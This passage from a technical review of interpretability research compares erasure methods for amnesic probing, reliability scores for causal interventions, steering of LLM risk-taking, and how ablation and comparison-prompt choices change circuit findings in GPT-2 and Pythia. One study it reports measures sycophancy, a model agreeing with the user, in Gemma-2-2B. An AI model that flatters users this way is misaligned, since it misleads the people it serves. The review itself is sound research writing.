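INLP removed fewer dimensions than the random control because its directions overlapped, which explains why the control did more damage. After INLP removed 779 directions, the activations still had about 110 independent dimensions. A control that removed the same number of dimensions as INLP, roughly 630, would probably have restored the original conclusion. In the original study, accuracy was 56.5% after 585 random directions and 12.3% after 738, so removing 630 should leave it above the 8.7% that BERT scored after INLP.

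The reversals in the table are therefore weak evidence against the original claims. INLP's main weakness here is that it removes too much. A model that gets only 9% of words right has lost nearly all its ability to predict words, so we can learn little about grammatical role from the size of the loss.

#### The control for mean projection

With mean projection, by contrast, the random control changes the activations too little. For grammatical role, the cosine between activations before and after removal was 0.83 with mean projection and 0.97 with the random control. Squaring these values suggests that mean projection removed about 31% of the activations' squared length and the random control about 6%. Some of the 14.5 points may therefore come from the size of the change rather than from what was removed. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling down their erasures.

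The pattern of errors suggests that size is only part of the explanation. After mean projection removed information about the 12 parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners and not at all on verbs. INLP lowered accuracy on particles such as "to" by 44 points, but neither newer method lowered it. However, the samples look small, and the particle result is consistent with a sample of just nine words.

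Mean projection and LEACE also give different estimates of how much BERT depends on each property. After either method, a new linear probe predicts grammatical role with 14.3% accuracy, but mean projection lowers BERT's accuracy about twice as much as LEACE does. The drops can differ because BERT's output layer is frozen, not retrained. Both methods support the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical role, but the estimate of how much depends on the method.

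### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose measuring the quality of an intervention before looking at the model's behaviour. They train separate validation probes on data not used to build the intervention. Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction for the target property comes to the intended result. Selectivity measures how little predictions for other properties change.

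For erasure, the intended result is a probe that gives all k values of the property equal probability. If δ is the total variation distance between two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), then

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · δ(prediction after, equal probabilities)
selectivity = 1 − δ(other property after, other property before) / m

Here m is the largest change possible, so both measures run from 0 to 1. Their harmonic mean is the intervention's reliability:

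reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity. But if the probe was confident to begin with, the intervention has almost no completeness, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is near zero.

A counterfactual intervention replaces a property's value instead of erasing the property. For example, it might change the activations for "the boy with the keys" to represent a plural subject. The intervention's completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's prediction and a prediction that gives the new value a probability of 1.

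Requiring a probe to give equal probabilities after erasure is a strict standard. Suppose the probe assigns 90% probability to "plural" for half of the texts and 90% to "singular" for the rest, regardless of the true number. Its accuracy is 50%, so it has no useful information about number, but the completeness is only 0.2. The low score still matters for behaviour, because a frozen model that uses the activations as this probe does would make confident random choices instead of ignoring number.

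#### Erasure against counterfactual interventions

Canby and colleagues tested the interventions on subject-verb agreement. The target property was the subject's grammatical number, and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys" in the example). The table gives each method's best reliability in the final layer of five models.

| Method | Type | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
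|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal prevents linear classifiers from detecting the property. AlterRep moves an activation to the other side of the decision boundaries of INLP's classifiers. FGSM changes the activation slightly so that a nonlinear probe's prediction moves towards the new value. Two related nonlinear methods scored about the same as FGSM.

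An earlier version of the paper, which tested only BERT, concluded that nonlinear interventions were more reliable in early and middle layers and linear ones in later layers, and that erasure was far less reliable than counterfactual intervention. In the latest version, published under the same title in December, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) describe nonlinear interventions as "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. The earlier conclusion about later layers held only for BERT, where AlterRep still does better in the last three.

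The new abstract also drops the claim about erasure, which the table does not clearly support. AlterRep outperforms INLP on BERT and GPT-2 but does worse on all three Pythia models. The nonlinear counterfactual methods do much better than erasure outside BERT, but the study includes no nonlinear erasure method, so its results cannot separate the benefit of replacing a value from the benefit of using a nonlinear probe.

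The scores are also not enough to choose an erasure method for amnesic probing. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE, and they measured selectivity on only one other property, so damage to anything else would not lower the score. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the four methods it tests do not include INLP, mean projection or LEACE.

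### Risk-taking: what models report and what they do

Removal can also test what a steering direction encodes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same direction changes both how risk-seeking a model says it is and how much risk it takes. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring self-report with two questionnaires and behaviour with two games. In one game the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other it chooses how far to pump up a balloon. Each extra card or pump increases both the reward and the risk of losing it.

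They built the directions from four sources and compared each with random directions. They counted an effect if it differed from the average for random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations and went the intended way.

| Source of the direction | Tests with an effect on behaviour | Tests with an effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
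| Descriptions of risk-taking people, or general personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Only the instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also mentions large quantities, so a direction built from it might just make the model choose bigger numbers.

#### Removing the wording

Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, covering task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. They projected these out of the steering directions themselves, as in neutral-text projection. The instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), and directions from the model's own choices kept 74%. Directions from all three sources that had affected self-report kept about 65% of that effect.

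Most of the loss for the instruction directions came from quantity. The researchers conclude that these directions affect behaviour mainly through wording. But in both games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so quantity may be part of the concept they are trying to isolate. They acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. A game in which the risky choice is the smaller number would help separate risk from quantity.

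The cleaned instruction directions never passed the threshold for an effect on behaviour, even at eight times the main dose. However, the interval for the remaining 32% excludes zero, so the result better supports an effect too weak to distinguish reliably from that of random directions than no effect at all.

The claim that descriptions of people change self-report but not behaviour still holds after the removal, because the effect on self-report remains and there was no effect on behaviour for the confound to explain. The claim that the model's own choices yield a direction for behaviour also holds. However, that direction kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it is poor evidence of a general disposition to take risks.

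#### Separate and joint removal

The researchers also removed one source's directions from another's. After they removed all the directions that affect self-report, the instruction directions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour, and the directions from the model's own choices kept 92%. This supports the claim that largely separate directions control what the models report and what they do.

Among the directions that affect self-report, the result depends on how many sources the researcher removes at once.

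| Direction | Effect left after removing each other source separately (average) | Effect left after removing both together |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 72% | 7% |
| General personality profiles | 76% | 33% |

Removing either of the other two sources alone reduces the effect of the risk descriptions by 28% on average. If these losses added up, removing both would leave about 44% of the effect. The actual loss is larger because two directions span a plane, which contains directions other than those two.

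For example, suppose a steering direction is v = (0, 1) and its effect is proportional to its second coordinate. Two other sources give the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). Removing a from v changes nothing, because the two are perpendicular. Removing b turns v into (−0.48, 0.64), which keeps 64% of the effect. But a and b together span the whole plane, so removing both reduces v to zero.

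A study that removes length, topic and format separately, each time from the original data, can miss what they explain together. But the joint result does not show that the shared part is a confound, because all three sources concern risk or personality, and what they share could be the model's representation of risk-taking.

The result was different again when Kocielnik and colleagues erased the twelve shortcut directions from the activations at every layer. Steering no longer changed self-report, whereas erasing twelve random directions instead left the effect of steering almost intact. But erasing the shortcut directions also shifted the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer a numerical questionnaire at all. The loss of the steering effect is therefore weak evidence about what the steering directions contain.

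### Null results after erasure

If erasing a property harms a model no more than a suitable random removal, the model may not use the property, or it may have already used it in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest the second explanation for phrase boundaries, because erasing them from BERT's final layer had no effect, but erasing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy when the word being predicted was hidden. The drop was largest in layers 5 to 7.

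Erasing a property at an earlier layer creates a different problem, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the word, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have used nonlinear traces that INLP had left, or recomputed the property from other information. So even if erasing a property at one layer doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use that property at other layers.

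The intervention may also be too weak. Canby and colleagues found that more complete interventions generally changed the models' choice of verb more, so a small change in behaviour can result from an incomplete intervention. Researchers can check for this by using the same method to erase a property the model must use, such as the number of the subject in an agreement task. If that has no effect either, the test cannot detect use.

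If the test is sensitive and the erasure works on new data, a null result can put an upper limit on how much the output depends on linearly readable information at that layer, but only for the task tested. For example, erasing information about where phrases end barely changed BERT's predictions when the word being predicted was visible, and removing random directions had an equally small effect. When the word was hidden, the same erasure lowered accuracy by 1.1 points more than random removal did.

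## Circuits and locations: how results depend on ablations and comparison prompts

Erasing a property tests whether a model uses it. Researchers ablate components to find out which ones produce a behavior, and they must choose what replaces each ablated component's output. That choice controls for some features of the prompt and not others, much as a removal method does for a probe.

The most studied example is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model completes about 80% of such sentences correctly.

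### Comparison prompts and baselines as controls

In resample ablation, the researcher runs the model on a comparison prompt and copies a component's output from that run into the run on the original prompt. If the component's output is the same for both prompts, copying it changes nothing. The method therefore holds fixed whatever the two prompts have in common.

Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes John the right answer but keeps the syntax, the setting and the pair of names. Changing it to "Anna gave" leaves three different names, so there is no single right answer. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many comparison prompts, and zero ablation replaces it with zeros.

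Suppose one component writes 3 units of "a name comes next" and 1 unit of preference for Mary over John. The replacements then have these effects:

| Replacement | "A name comes next" | Preference for Mary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over three-name prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Output from the "Mary gave" prompt | 3 | −1 |

Averaging removes only the preference, while the "Mary gave" prompt reverses it, which doubles the measured effect. A component that wrote only "a name comes next" would look important under zero ablation but irrelevant under averaging or the "Mary gave" prompt. Zero ablation also gives the later layers an input unlike anything they receive on ordinary text, which may cause some of the damage.

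A comparison prompt is a good control only if it matches the original on everything except the feature under study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes one way to build such prompts, by changing only the cue that determines the answer and keeping the number of tokens the same so that positions line up. *CircuitSteer* (2026) tested unmatched comparison texts, using multiple-choice questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in the small model Gemma-2-2B. When the comparison texts came from Wikipedia or the web, circuit discovery failed completely, because everything specific to multiple-choice questions also differed. The effect of using unmatched texts depended on the behaviour under study.

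The choice of comparison input may matter less when the options all alter the same material. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering protein sequences to find the circuit a protein model uses to detect repeats. It concluded that the choice affected how compact the circuit was more than which mechanism it captured.

### What the name circuit was tested on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a circuit's score depends on such choices. They reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the name circuit using Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, which compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name to the wrong one:

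faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's preference for the right name) / (full model's preference)

Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name prompts, except at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and obtained a score of 87%. Other reasonable methods gave scores from below 0% to above 100%. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while resample ablation and ablating at every token position lowered it. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, so the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

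A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on real prompts.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of prompts. The circuit scored higher when the sentence began "John and Mary" than when it began "Mary and John". *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the name task on average but was involved only when the names were in the "John and Mary" order.

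Miller and colleagues tested whether the choice of ablation changes which circuit is correct, using tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In it, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing discovery algorithms that used resample ablation, and none of them fully recovered it. All three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly when the correct answer was also based on resample ablation.

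Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who wants only the part that chooses between names. In the terms used earlier for removal methods, the two ablations are non-equivalent (Type N). A circuit that passes only one of the two tests may do only one of the two tasks.

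### How much of the model the ablation replaces

Later results on the choice of ablation seem to conflict. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits with resample ablation and then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a Python documentation task, accuracy fell to zero for the circuits in two models, but a circuit in a third still scored 0.92. The drops may have occurred because a comparison prompt shares many details with the original prompt, and averaging over prompts loses them.

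By contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reached the same conclusions with zero ablation as with mean ablation. It studied six tasks in five models and found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are not specific to their task. With one discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than removing other tasks' circuits did, but only by 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 points under mean ablation. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific under both ablations. For circuits of heads and blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks.

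The two studies ablate opposite parts of the model. Li and Subramani replace the circuit, a small share of the components, and leave the rest running. *Circuit Condensation* keeps the circuit and replaces everything else, so the later layers receive mostly replacement values. The paper's explanation is that results become more sensitive to the choice of ablation as more connections are replaced. Circuits that held up under a different ablation generally kept most of the model.

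In Li and Subramani's study, the method of scoring components affected the circuits far more than the choice of ablation did. Circuits that two standard methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from separate papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

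### Adjusting for topic when locating toxicity

Researchers can write comparison prompts for the name task because they know which word matters. Toxic replies have no such single cue, and they are more common on some topics, such as politics. A component that responds to politics may therefore seem responsible for toxicity. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) reweights prompts to balance their topics, then estimates how much of a prompt's effect on toxicity passes through each MLP block in two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. After the adjustment, the effect was spread more evenly over the blocks, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised.

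The evidence is preliminary. The researchers sorted the prompts into only three topics, with toxicity rates of 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% in Bloomz and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% in Phi-3-mini. If the three groups are about equal in size, topic explains roughly 0.1% of the variance in toxicity in Bloomz and half that in Phi-3-mini. A confound this weak leaves little to adjust for, and the flatter pattern may partly come from the reweighting itself.

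The method also requires overlap, meaning that the same activation must occur with different prompts. This rarely happens, because a prompt completely determines a model's activations. Fotouhi and colleagues reduced the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions to lessen the problem, but they acknowledge that the overlap assumption may still fail. They had not yet tested whether disabling the blocks they identified makes the model less toxic, which would be more direct evidence of where toxicity arises.

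### Every published setting on one task

Mahale's study of the name task in GPT-2 small is the largest test of how circuit claims depend on analysis choices. Mahale examined whether two competent analysts would write the same statement about a model in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Each statement covers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and took every option from published code.

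The grid had 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate was 0.73 and the modal share was 0.41. Holding one choice fixed at a time had the following effect.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | – |
| Metric for scoring circuits | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation method | 0.701 | 0.030 |
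| Discovery method | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Comparison prompts | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The ablation method and the comparison prompts are the two choices that act as controls, and neither alone accounts for much of the disagreement. They may matter more together, because their interaction accounts for most of the variation in circuit size, and size strongly affects the claim. The table only includes results for fixing one choice at a time, so it doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if analysts agreed on both.

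#### Early layers or late layers

The most common claim, supported by 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour is distributed and lies mainly in early layers, followed by the claim that it is sparse and lies mainly in late layers, with 28%. Mahale points out that these claims contradict each other, but circuit size explains much of the contradiction. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim. It was almost certainly "early and distributed", because no other claim that fits such large circuits was common enough to include them all. If so, these circuits make up 87% of the specifications behind that claim.

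A circuit that large probably includes nearly every head and MLP block, so it has no real location. Whether it counts as "early" or "late" depends on the rule for circuits that cover the whole model. The disagreement is therefore largely between circuits of a few connections and circuits that contain most of the model's components.

Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the flip rate to 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits. Both figures include the two largest sizes, at which every circuit gives the same claim. Without those sizes, Mahale's results imply flip rates of 0.45 for real circuits and 0.70 for random ones. Discovered circuits therefore give more consistent claims than random ones, but two small circuits of equal size still lead to different claims almost half the time. The overall flip rate was still 0.27 when the statement also left out size, so the named layers themselves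 changed.

#### Limits of the study

Mahale is the sole author, and the study covers one model and one task. The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit for 52% of the specifications, which dropped out of the results. Almost all the specifications that scored a circuit by comprehensiveness, meaning how much performance the model loses without it, remained, but between 63% and 78% dropped out for each of the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for just over half of the results instead of the planned quarter, and a more balanced set could have a different flip rate.

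Some of the published options, such as zero and mean ablation, also test different things. The 0.73 is therefore the disagreement to expect between analysts who follow different published examples, not a measure of how robust one precisely stated claim would be. But fixing the ablation method barely reduced the disagreement, so differences in what the ablations test can't explain most of it.

Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, with 924 combinations of discovery settings. He had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

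### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Two circuits with different components might still carry out the same computation. The flip rate would then reflect only which of several equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for this objection.

The researchers gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which the same five words appeared twice. The model had to copy the word that followed them the first time. The task was the same in every condition, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Rare words also tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lower-case words and matched the bands on length. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and condition.

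The connections unique to one band were useful for all of them. Adding them to the connections that all five conditions shared raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. So although circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, this may not mean that models process rare and common words differently. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuit's accuracy. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions from the same band, but each circuit worked as well on the other extractions' data as on its own.

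The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and using the same procedure, they found that the two circuits differed in structure and function.

With resample ablation, band-specific connections helped their own band slightly but significantly more than other bands. With mean ablation the difference was not significant, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the original advantage to resampling. But in the three largest models, the average advantage was two to four times as large with mean ablation (0.068 instead of 0.016 in Pythia-410M), so the lack of significance there probably reflects noisier measurements rather than a smaller effect. The main result, that most of the benefit transfers, holds under both ablations, though less strongly for the largest model under mean ablation.

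#### Mahale's reply

Mahale argues that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. His circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples about whether the answer was right. To allow for chance agreement, he calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015, and chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

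This is good evidence that the circuits behave differently under ablation, but weaker evidence that they implement different mechanisms. About a third of the circuits have only 10 connections, and accuracy was as low as 51% for one circuit size. Circuits that barely perform the task will fail on different examples even if they are fragments of one mechanism.

Kappa may also be too strict for accurate circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on roughly 79% to 92%, close to the reported 78% to 93%. Their circuits may therefore also have a kappa near zero, even though they passed the transfer tests. When a circuit makes few errors, those errors may depend on small disturbances from the ablation rather than on how the circuit works. Researchers could settle the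 question for the name task by applying the transfer tests to Mahale's circuits and separately comparing circuits of similar size and accuracy.

Even if the objection is right, it defends only claims that can hold for many different circuits, such as the claim that the model copies by finding the earlier occurrence. It does not defend the claim that the behaviour lies in the late layers, which would be false of a circuit in the early layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves advise against treating a single circuit as the unique mechanism, and recommend extracting several and keeping the connections that most of them share.

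### Choices made when comparing circuits

Some differences in results come from choices researchers may not realize they made. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran ACDC, a circuit-discovery algorithm that removes connections one at a time, and changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits varied substantially. With another algorithm, changing only the names in the prompts altered the circuit.

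Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem in the comparison itself. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in each had an average overlap of 0.666, or about eight shared heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the models, circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

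They also grouped the connections by layer and type. The overlap between the highest-ranked groups was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 they got by drawing groups at random with probability proportional to score. Without that baseline, 0.163 might have looked like modest evidence of a shared circuit.

Claims about relative size were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different checkpoints and ranked them by the share of components in their circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction and when they represented two parts of each attention head separately instead of together. But when they chose circuits to stay within a fixed loss of performance, raising the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08 changed the ranking. Researchers who claim that one training method produces smaller circuits therefore have to specify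 how much loss they allowed.
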